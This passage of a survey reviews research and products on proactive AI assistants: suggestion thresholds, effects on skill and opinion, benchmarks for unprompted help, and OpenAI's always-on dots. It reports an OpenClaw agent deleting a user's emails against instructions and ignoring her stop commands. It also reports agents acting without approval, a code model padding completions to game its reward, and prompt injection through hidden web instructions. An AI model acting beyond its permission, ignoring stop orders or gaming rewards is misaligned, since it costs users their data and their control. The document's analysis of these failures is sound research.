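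0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a reward-maximizing model shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. LookOut's formula gives the same threshold, with a harm of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.75. Under these rewards, an unwanted suggestion is a third as bad as an accepted one is good. If Copilot's 15% score was a true probability of acceptance, its cutoff implied a harm-to-benefit ratio of about one to six.

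The training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people typed about as much as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones to read.

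GitHub Copilot now also offers "next edit suggestions," which predict the next change a programmer will make to existing code.

### Why acceptance is an incomplete target

An assistant that offered only closing brackets might have an excellent acceptance rate but save almost no work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters stayed in the final code, which helps to exclude suggestions that people accept and then delete.

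During the new training, an early version of the model learned to write longer completions padded with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for these.

Judging an assistant by clicks can also favor a more irritating version. Students in Chen and colleagues' study opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version than with the basic one (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences weren't statistically significant, but they fit the students' complaints about distraction.

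Code that stays in the program may still be wrong, or its owner may not understand it. Some students in Pu and colleagues' study were tempted to accept code because it looked convincing and then move on. Some useful help also adds no text of its own. Writers in Zhang and colleagues' study valued questions that made them notice a neglected point of view, and several didn't want the AI to write the answer. One thought the button for generating answers shouldn't always be available, because people would get into the habit of clicking it. A measure based on retained text would miss the value of the questions and count answers generated out of habit as useful if writers kept them.

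### Effects on skill

None of the studies of proactive assistants above tested people again without the assistant, so they can't show whether it weakened anyone's ability. Several other experiments did test people without AI, but mostly after help they had asked for.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. As The Decoder notes, the assistant was a chat interface and the task took an hour, so the trial is evidence about requested help over a short period.

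How people used the assistant seemed to matter. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the less able or less interested may have delegated more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people. AI help made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

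Other experiments also suggest that AI help can reduce learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%. The students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the gap. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without it by 17%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers weaker evidence. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't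 asked, but they may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

Unprompted help could harm people's skills more or less than help they request. Someone who asks for help has at least noticed being stuck and put the problem into words, which is part of the skill. An assistant that acts first removes that step and may supply an answer before the person has tried. But it can also offer a hint or a question where a person in a hurry would have requested the solution, and people ignore many of its offers. To find out which kind of help does more harm, researchers would have to give two groups the same help, unprompted in one and on request in the other, and then test both without it.

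So far, the only evidence is people's own impressions. Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the AI to write code and shifted to watching and reviewing. One felt less ownership of the program the more proactive the assistant was, and several worried that they no longer understood their code. Another said it made little difference who typed the code.

### Effects on opinion

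Researchers have tested more directly whether unrequested suggestions influence people's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw gray text that continued their sentences, from a model the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people whose assistant opposed social media were more likely to argue that it harms society than people who wrote alone, and those whose assistant favored it were more likely to argue that it is good for society. The writers' own views also shifted.

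*Reactive Writers* (2026) used 1,290 writing sessions to trace how an assistant's suggestions can influence what people write. An assistant with a positive slant often suggested text about global connectivity, and one with a critical slant often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The same topics became more common in the finished essays, though the match was imperfect. So the suggestions influenced which considerations people wrote about, as well as which side they took.

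The researchers slanted these models on purpose, and an ordinary assistant's bias may be weaker or harder to identify. The study also compared the models' suggestions with no suggestions, so it doesn't show that unrequested text is more persuasive than an answer someone asked for. But the slant affected what the writers argued even though they could have ignored every suggestion by continuing to type.

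## Benchmarks for agents that start work unprompted

Most benchmarks for language models give the model a request and score the response. A benchmark for proactive agents has no request to check the response against, and sometimes the best response is to do nothing. The designers must establish whether the person needed help at each moment in the test. They have relied on outside annotators, the person's next actions, scripts that specify the need in advance, and the physical state of a task. The choice of method affects whether agents seem to help too much or too little.

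### Scoring silence

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced ProactiveBench, which later work builds on. They recorded people's typing, mouse use, clipboard and browsing during coding, writing and everyday tasks. A language model turned the logs into short descriptions, such as "The user opens a new browser tab". The test set contains 233 of these real events. After each one, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent because it predicts that the user needs nothing. It is correct if it proposes a task the user would accept, or if it stays silent when the user has no need.

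Three annotators gave the verdicts for each event. They read the event record and accepted or rejected each of five proposals written by language models, rejecting all five if the record showed no need. The researchers then trained a model to imitate these verdicts and used it to score the agents. It matched the annotators' majority verdict on 92% of 120 entries kept out of its training. GPT-4o, without this training, approved every offer that annotators thought was unneeded.

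The main score, *F1*, combines positive predictive value (PPV, here the share of offers the user accepts) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

Most of the models offered too much help. GPT-4o recognized 98% of the cases where the simulated user needed help, but the user rejected 52% of its offers. GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide to someone who had only opened a code editor. Training a small model, Qwen2-7B, on 6,790 synthetic events raised its F1 score from 61% to 66%, but the simulated user still rejected half of its offers. Claude 3 Sonnet recognized only 27% of the cases where help was needed, and the user rejected 63% of its offers.

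An agent can also improve its score by proposing more tasks at once, and the score doesn't count the extra reading this requires. GPT-4o's rejection rate fell from 52% to 36% when it could propose three tasks and only one had to be acceptable. Chen and colleagues' persistent coding assistant showed five suggestions at a time, and fewer than half of its users preferred it to ordinary chat.

An unrelated benchmark, also called *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 22 models that interpret images would ask the user to improve the view, for example by moving an object that blocks the camera. Its scores don't measure when an agent should offer help.

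### Estimating need and acceptance separately

Someone may need help but not want a particular offer, or accept an offer they didn't need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore built an agent that estimates two probabilities: that the person needs help (p_need) and that they would accept it (p_accept). It makes an offer only if:

p_accept ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a miss. When the need is certain, this threshold has the same form as LookOut's. As the need becomes less likely, the agent must be more confident that the person will accept. If the two costs are equal and p_need is 0.9, the threshold for p_accept is 0.53. If p_need is 0.2, the threshold is 0.83. The agent would make an offer with a 70% chance of acceptance in the first case but not the second.

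To save time and computing power, PRISM uses slow, step-by-step reasoning only when its estimate is close to the threshold. Here are its results on Lu and colleagues' ProactiveBench, with some of the other models for comparison:

| Model | Sensitivity | Offers accepted (PPV) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained by Lu and colleagues | 100% | 50% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 72% | 83% |
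| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 99% | 77% | 87% |

PRISM's rejection rate of 23% is less than half of GPT-4o's, but most of this difference comes from the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, which had a rejection rate of only 27% without PRISM. PRISM mainly raised sensitivity, from 74% to 99%. The model tested in *PRISM* had also learned from another model's filtered examples, so this comparison doesn't show how much the decision rule alone contributed.

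Human experts also scored PRISM and DeepSeek-R1. They rejected 26% of PRISM's offers and 30% of DeepSeek-R1's, so PRISM still led narrowly.

### Learning from when people ask for help

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies needs from people's behavior instead of relying on annotators, who have to guess what another person would have wanted. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use by volunteers, mostly students, taking a screenshot every second. They counted each time a volunteer turned to an AI tool as a moment of need. LookOut learned similarly, by noting when users opened the calendar themselves.

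The agent sees the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person needs help and, if so, what kind. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Max and Llama-3.1-8B. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate and got the timing right 64% of the time. No model identified the right kind of help more than 38% of the time through prompting alone.

With plain prompts, the models' F1 scores for timing ranged from 66% to 70%, close to the 67% that a program would score by always interrupting. The published figures imply that people asked for help in half of the test moments, so such a program would have 50% precision and 100% recall.

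In the full record of 28,528 events, only about 25% involved an AI tool. If DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its test error rates across that record, about 34% of its interruptions would be correct, compared with 61% on the test. The real figure might be higher, because the researchers chose no-request moments that looked like moments with a request, and ordinary ones should be easier to recognize.

Real data was also much better for training. With 741 real examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62%. The two kinds of data differ in timing. People's requests to AI tools came in bursts with long gaps between them. When a language model chose at which of the same moments to make a request, its requests were spread much more evenly. On a scale where 1 is extremely bursty and 0 is random, people scored 0.79 and the model 0.17. This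 is a reason to be wary of benchmarks in which a language model plays the user.

ProAgentBench uses people's requests to a chatbot as labels for when help was needed, so it counts help they would never have thought to ask for as a false alarm. Such help, like pointing out an error they hadn't noticed, might be the most valuable kind. The benchmark also treats an interruption just before each request as welcome, though some people may have wanted to work out their question first.

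### When to give the next instruction

In some physical tasks, observers can see when help becomes useful. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of people wearing mixed-reality headsets as they followed instructions for jobs such as binding a notebook. The assistant in the recordings gave the next step only when asked. The researchers wanted to know whether newer models could tell when to give it unasked.

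Two of them marked when the objects reached their correct final state in each small step. They then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GPT-5 (5.1 and 5.4), Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision on 1,179 steps. If a person finished a step ten seconds before moving on, and the model would have spoken 8.5 seconds before they moved on, it saved 85% of the possible time. Speaking before the step was finished counted as a false alarm, which could confuse the person or cause a mistake.

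| Method | Possible time saved | Steps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking video every second | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4, checking an image every second | 32% | 20% |
| Timer set to an expert's time | 36% | 40% |
| Timer set to an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 24% | 19% |

The video method was right in 83% of its individual checks, the highest figure in the study, but it gave a false alarm in almost half of the steps. It checks every second, so it has many chances to give the single wrong "yes" that triggers the next instruction. The second method in the table estimates how long a step will take, waits that long, and then checks whether to wait longer. It makes fewer checks and gives far fewer false alarms.

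Few of the methods beat the simple timers. Andrist and colleagues decided against a live trial for now because frequent errors would frustrate people and make it hard to judge the timing of the correct interventions.

### Needs that people imply

Other tests start with a request and score whether the agent notices what the person left out. In one example from *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading a hatchback after work the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation so that the things needed first come out first.

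The benchmark has 198 conversations with 624 scored replies. One language model plans each conversation, writes the scoring criteria in advance and later judges the replies. A simulated user writes the messages. Of the 16 models tested, the best passed 73% of the early tests, which require an inference from one detail, and 75% of the later ones, which require combining several. On tests that came after the user indicated that the task was finished, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed only 37%, and 14 of the 16 passed fewer than 20%. In most failures, the model made a generic closing remark or repeated work already done.

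GPT-5.4 was both the planner and the judge, which may have biased the results toward its successor, GPT-5.5. On the tests after a finished task, GPT-5.5 led the next-best model by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 points when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge and 5.0 points when Kimi K2.6 was.

People seem to like this kind of help. Harfi and colleagues showed raters pairs of replies by the same model, one written normally and one written with the scoring criteria in view. Excluding ties, raters preferred the second in 80% of 144 comparisons. But they judged each exchange on its own, and might have tired of an assistant that added advice to every message. The benchmark measures missed needs but not unnecessary help, because it scores only replies where there is an unstated need.

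*π-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to work that spans many sessions. Its five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each give the agent 20 tasks. Their requests leave out a total of 524 requirements that the agent could infer or ask about, such as a file-naming rule from an earlier session. The proactivity score is the share of these requirements that the agent meets unprompted or asks about before the user has to state them. A separate completeness score measures the work against a checklist written by human experts.

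Among nine models, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, at 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it did much of the work but left users to explain more of what they wanted. The gap between the two scores was largest for legal handoffs, where models averaged 84% for completeness and 38% for proactivity, often because they drafted the requested document but didn't mention missing materials or follow-up actions.

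Removing related earlier sessions from agents' memory lowered the proactivity score by 9.5 points on average and completeness by 2.5. But a relevant question earns as much proactivity credit as meeting the requirement without asking, and irrelevant questions don't reduce the score, so an agent could score well and still pester its user.

### Proactivity-Gym

Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also tests whether an agent goes as far as the user wants and no further. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, in areas such as research, travel, finance and health. The agent can read messages and files, use tools, and schedule its own follow-ups. Its actions affect what happens later, so if it never orders a product, for example, there will be no delivery problem to solve.

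Each scenario comes with three versions of the user. The "Reviewer" wants to approve changes, the "Planner" lets the agent prepare things within a task, and the "Operator" also lets it carry out specified actions.

In one scenario, Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent answers, works out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Jordan has only 20 minutes to talk, but reviewing the purchase would take 10 minutes and discussing the warranty would take 20. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait for weeks, so the agent should deal with the purchase and explicitly postpone the warranty. The scenario has three versions of Jordan, and only the Operator lets the agent place the £160 order for the monitor and cable without asking. On Sunday, the monitor's price falls to £135. If Jordan has bought it, the agent should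 prepare a claim for the £15 difference, but all three versions of Jordan want to approve the claim before the agent submits it.

The researchers wrote the tasks and the correct responses, and used language models to help refine the descriptions. In some tasks the correct response is to do nothing, because the need has passed or someone has already met it. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only writes the reply, so an agent can't talk the simulated user into approving something the rules don't allow.

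Agents receive four scores:

- *Task capability* (0–100) combines fixed checks, such as whether the agent consulted the right records, with AI judges' assessments of the work. It ignores whether the agent had permission.
- *Timing* is the share of runs in which the agent chose the urgent one of two competing tasks and explicitly postponed the other.
- *Depth match* is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted: preparing, suggesting or carrying out the action.
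- *AI-judged trust* (1–5) is two AI judges' average rating of how trustworthy the agent would seem to the user.

The researchers tested nine models in up to three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. There were 23 combinations in all, with 90 runs each. The table shows four of the models, averaged over their harnesses:

| Model | Task capability | Timing | Depth match | AI-judged trust |
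|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

Agents that are better at the work are evidently not much better at judging how much of it to do without approval, which depth match measures. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 was more than three times as capable as the tiny Qwen model, but its depth match was only about 10 percentage points higher. Setting GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to the highest level in one harness raised its task capability from 50.0 to 58.9, but its depth match only from 51.2% to 53.9%. Moving Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw made it more capable and much better at timing, but lowered its depth match by 3.8 points.

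The low timing scores are partly due to strict marking. Across all models, agents chose the urgent task in 44% of cases but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. An agent that dealt with Jordan's purchase but never mentioned the warranty would score zero.

In many of the depth errors, the agent did too little. When the user had delegated an action, agents made no valid attempt at it 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 made none 46% of the time. Oh and colleagues see this as reluctance to act, but some of the agents may not have noticed the task.

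The trust ratings from the two AI judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not seem to reflect these mismatches. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5 for trust even though it chose the wrong depth in almost half of its tasks. The ratings correlated strongly with task capability (r = 0.70) but weakly with depth match (r = 0.23). The two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, but this agreement doesn't validate the rankings if both judges give too little weight to permission.

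### How people reacted to unapproved actions

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge proactive agents. All of them were familiar with language models, and 24 were students. They read 14 scenarios, including four week-long records of an agent at work, and imagined being the user. In those four records the agent's work was always correct, but it didn't always go as far as the user had asked. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the second, fourth and seventh days.

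The language-class booking came from one of these records. On the second day the agent asked before booking a review session, and on the fourth day it booked one without asking. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from following the user's preference to violating it, and rose by 1.27 when the agent returned to following it. In the record where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the appropriateness of the final action 4.71 out of 5.

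Doing too little also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants generally found unnecessary questions easier to forgive than unauthorized actions. They chose between an agent that followed the user's preference but made a small mistake in the work, and one that did the work perfectly but ignored the preference. When the user wanted to approve actions, participants chose the agent that followed the preference 68% of the time. When the user had delegated the action, they chose it only 15% of the time, preferring perfect work even if the agent asked for approval it didn't need.

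When the quality of the work was equal, participants chose the agent that followed the user's instruction in 86% of cases where they shared the user's preference and 91% of cases where they didn't, so these choices didn't just reflect their own tastes.

Timing mattered more than small errors. Only 27% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work for computing power or a usage allowance, while 98% accepted help prepared overnight that needed corrections in the morning. Even when the agent could work immediately without using scarce resources, and its work would take only ten minutes to review, 64% preferred the overnight option. One participant preferred immediate help so they could correct the agent before it went too far in the wrong direction.

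The participants were reading about someone else's calendar, so their answers may not predict how they would react to an agent working in their own. Their ratings are also not directly comparable with the AI judges' ratings, because the judges rated real agent runs, in which the quality of the work varied too, while the people rated records in which it was always good. Giving the judges the same records would be a fairer comparison.

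### Do agents help too much or too little?

The answer depends partly on whether a test can catch unnecessary help:

| Test | Who or what decides the right answer | Can waiting or silence be right? | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench | Annotators, imitated by a model | Yes | Too many offers |
| ProAgentBench | When people used an AI tool | Yes | Too many interruptions |
| Next-step timing | The state of the objects | Yes, until the step is finished | Speaking too early |
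| ProactBench | Criteria written by a language model | No | Little useful help after a task ends |
| π-Bench | Requirements based on experts' work | No | Leaving users to supply requirements |
| Proactivity-Gym | Rules written by researchers | Sometimes | Not acting when the user has delegated |

The same agent might offer help too readily when someone is working quietly, fail to add a useful thought at the end of a conversation, and ask for approval of something the user has already authorized. The first two faults concern whether help is needed, and the third concerns intervention depth. Training the agent to be "more proactive" in general could fix the second and third faults but make the first worse.

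The comparison also mixes generations of models. Lu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the newer models in Fu and colleagues' results made far fewer unwanted offers on the same benchmark.

### What the scores leave out

F1 doesn't account for how much harm an unwanted offer does or how much good a welcome one does. On ProactiveBench, people would accept about 48 of every 100 offers from GPT-4o and 77 of every 100 from PRISM. GPT-4o's offers are therefore better than silence only if an unwanted offer does less than about 0.9 times as much harm as a welcome one does good. For PRISM, the limit is about 3.4 times. The rewards Cursor described for its code suggestions set the ratio of harm to good at one to three, and at that ratio both agents would be better than silence. At a ratio of four to one, neither would be.

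How much an interruption bothers a user also changes over a day. ProactiveBench scores each event separately, so the tenth unwanted offer counts the same as the first. Proactivity-Gym is more realistic because its simulated users' trust depends on what the agent has done before and affects what they approve. But the researchers wrote the rules for how that trust changes, and a real user might react differently or switch the agent off.

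With simulated users, researchers can test every agent on the same simulated week and repeat it many times. They can also count the needs an agent misses, because the script specifies needs that a real person might never mention. But doing well only shows that an agent can find the needs the benchmark's designers thought of.

None of these benchmarks measures whether people are better off with the agent than without it. Researchers could test this by showing or withholding real offers at random and comparing what happens next, as micro-randomized trials do with phone prompts. They could then estimate the average effect of an offer without deciding whether the person needed it.

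## Personal agents that work in the background

The simulated assistants in Proactivity-Gym follow someone's messages for days and schedule their own follow-ups. OpenAI released a similar agent to paying customers the same month the benchmark appeared. Its launch announcement, *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026), describes *dots* as always-on agents that can work on their own. Dots read people's real inboxes and can spend their real money, so the rules about when they may act matter more than in a simulation.

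### What a dot can read and do

A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It uses a computer and browser that OpenAI hosts for it, and plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The owner chooses which apps to connect and can message the dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner and learns how they like to work.

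While the owner is busy with something else, the dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls *proactive research*. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an example in which someone reports a bug in OpenAI's own Slack and dots immediately start investigating. Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026).

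For this research, a dot has only read-only tools, so it can see that two meetings clash but can't move either of them. The limit suits a search that runs all day for needs that usually don't exist, because many of the dot's guesses will be wrong. A wrong guess doesn't change any messages or calendar entries, and the owner loses at most the time it takes to dismiss a notification.

Reading still carries some risk, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that could influence what an AI agent does later, an attack called *prompt injection*. OpenAI says its protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

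The table sorts some of a dot's tasks by intervention depth. The examples come from Reynar, Keverenge and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

| Depth | What the dot does | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare material | Investigates a bug that someone reported in Slack | Nothing yet |
| Suggest | Sees that its owner is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two meals with prices | Picks one |
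| Ask for approval | Shows the complete food order before placing it | Approves or declines |
| Ask for approval | Finds that a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and checks the store's price-match policy | Approves the refund request |
| Leave it to the owner | Takes no part in changing a password | Changes it personally |

In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell draws a similar line between letting an AI find a better internet deal and letting it sign the owner up with a new provider. OpenAI also describes a less clear case, in which a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. That could mean drafting a new schedule for the organizer or writing to the volunteers.

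Owners can change these boundaries by writing Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. They can also follow the work in an activity view, stop or redirect it there, and pause the dot altogether. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes further controls over when ChatGPT may read a connected account and when it may act in it. These controls can't override an employer's policies or the access the app's provider allows. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

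### One approval can cover a lot

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. The dot asks to sign in, and the owner checks the website's address and approves the login. If the password comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says it never reaches the AI model.

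The dot then stays signed in until the website's session expires or the owner clears the cookies. So an approval that feels like a single decision is closer to advance permission, and its length depends on the website. If an owner approves a login so that the dot can check one phone bill, the dot may still have access to the account the following week, when it is working on something else. Other rules may stop it from changing the phone plan, but the login approval alone doesn't limit it to the bill. The permission ledger that Tang and colleagues proposed would record the purpose and an expiry date as well as the account.

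Xcelcor advises owners to check four things before they approve a login: which websites the dot may open, which password manager they have connected, what the dot remembers, and whether OpenAI trains its models on the dot's work.

At launch, companies on the Enterprise plan got dots only if an administrator turned them on. OpenAI now describes them as enabled by default on that plan. Each employee still creates their own dot, but they may now get a proactive agent because nobody at the company decided against it.

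### An invoice that nobody had sent

One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Reynar quotes.

Reading is enough for the first step. Suppose the dot finds an email agreeing a fee, sees that the article has appeared, and finds no invoice in the sent mail. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the writer needs to send an invoice. The writer may have billed through the publication's website or agreed by phone to wait until January, and the dot can't learn either fact by searching the mailbox further.

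LookOut's method for setting thresholds shows what approval is worth here. The values below are invented, and measure each outcome in minutes of the writer's time:

| | Invoice is due, correct and wanted now | Something is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | +60 | −30 |
| Ask first | +59 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking costs the writer a minute either way. Sending a wrong invoice costs half an hour of apologies and corrections. The two thresholds are:

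- *From doing nothing to asking:* 1 ÷ (1 + 59), or about 0.02
- *From asking to sending:* (30 − 1) ÷ [(30 − 1) + (60 − 59)] = 29 ÷ 30, or about 0.97

The dot should therefore ask even if its guess is probably wrong, and send the invoice without asking only if it is almost certain. Few guesses based on a mailbox would be that reliable.

Most invoices can wait a day, but a deadline lowers the threshold for sending. If the publication is about to close its accounts and a late answer would cut the value of asking from 59 minutes to 20, the threshold falls to 29 ÷ 69, or about 0.42.

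If the dot sent the invoice by itself, its mistakes would also reach the publication, and the writer could only apologize for them instead of deleting a draft. The dot would need standing permission to send email, which a prompt injection could exploit, and the writer would no longer see the bank details and the amount before they went out.

Sending the invoice would also make a decision that the writer may want to make, since freelancers sometimes delay a bill to keep a client happy. In Oh and colleagues' study, trust fell when an agent skipped an approval that the user wanted, even though its work was correct. Suppose this loss of trust is equivalent to losing only five minutes. Sending a correct invoice unasked is then worth 55 minutes, less than the 59 for asking. Asking is better whether or not the invoice is correct, so no degree of confidence would justify sending it unasked.

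Advance permission can remove that penalty. The writer might tell the dot to wait two days after an article appears, then send any invoice under $500 if the publication has paid before. The dot would still need to report each invoice, because the writer might have already billed the publication another way.

### Useful catches and too many questions

Ortiz, who covered the December release in *Dots opens up* (2026), had been skeptical of agents and had rarely found a helpful use for one. Ortiz then set up a dot and, without giving it any further input, began to receive notifications about things it had noticed, which were good enough to change Ortiz's mind.

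That account comes from one enthusiastic user, and OpenAI chose the invoice story for its own launch. Neither account shows how often dots raise things that don't matter, or what they overlook.

Asking for approval also has a drawback, which grows with every request. The best figures come from coding agents, which mostly do assigned work. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Some of those approvals are surely considered, but people who almost always say yes tend to stop reading the requests.

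Asking is less useful when the owner doesn't pay attention to the requests. If the writer in the invoice example approved half of the wrong invoices without noticing, a wrong invoice would waste an average of 16 minutes even when the dot asked first. The threshold for asking would rise from about 0.02 to 0.21. An agent that asks about everything may therefore protect its owner less than one that asks only about actions that are hard to undo.

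Anthropic's alternative to user approval is to have a second model review actions before they run. In its tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. This makes it a reasonable replacement for approvals that people give without reading, but a poor one for a careful person's decision about a payment.

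Reynar raises a different problem, which is whose needs the agent looks for. Suppose a software vendor emails an office manager to say that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may flag the message to the manager, but the operations lead, who had planned to cancel some licenses before the renewal, finds out only if the manager passes the news on. Reynar's company sells a product that shares such messages with a whole team, so this is partly a sales argument, but the gap is real. To close it, an agent would have to share one person's mail with others, which requires more permission than reading it does.

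### Other companies' agents

Meta launched Muse a few weeks before dots appeared. Keverenge describes it as having similar ambitions to act across people's apps and services.

Google's CC, an experimental agent introduced in December 2025, was designed to do less on its own. It reads its owner's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emails the owner a briefing every morning. The briefing can include draft messages and calendar links, and the owner decides whether to use them.

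The fixed delivery time also avoids most of the timing problem. People can read a morning email when they like, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether they're busy. But the email can't help with something that becomes urgent at two in the afternoon. A dot can, though it has to judge whether the news is worth an interruption.

### An agent that forgot to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's AI lab, described on X how an agent had deleted her emails against her instructions. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to do anything until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

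Yue's explanation was a process called *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary kept the task of cleaning up the inbox but left out the instruction to wait.

She had first tried the same workflow on a small test inbox, where it worked for weeks. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial never tested the part of the system that failed. Tests of a "confirm first" rule should therefore use jobs at least as long as the real ones.

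The agent had correctly inferred that Yue wanted a tidier inbox. It failed on intervention depth, going from suggesting the action to carrying it out. The override also failed, and the agent kept going despite the messages from her phone.

A read-only connection would have prevented the deletions regardless of what the agent remembered. Email software that refused any deletion without confirmed approval would have prevented them too. An instruction in a conversation is a weaker safeguard because it works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. OpenAI's read-only research and separate check are safeguards of the stronger kind, provided the model can't turn them off.

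### What developers' written rules say

Software limits can't cover every case, so developers also publish rules for how their models should use the access they have.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the revised spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values. An agent therefore has some reason to act on inferred needs, because people value many things they never ask for. But if an agent has been told to confirm before acting, it needs far more than a guess that its owner wouldn't mind before it skips that step.

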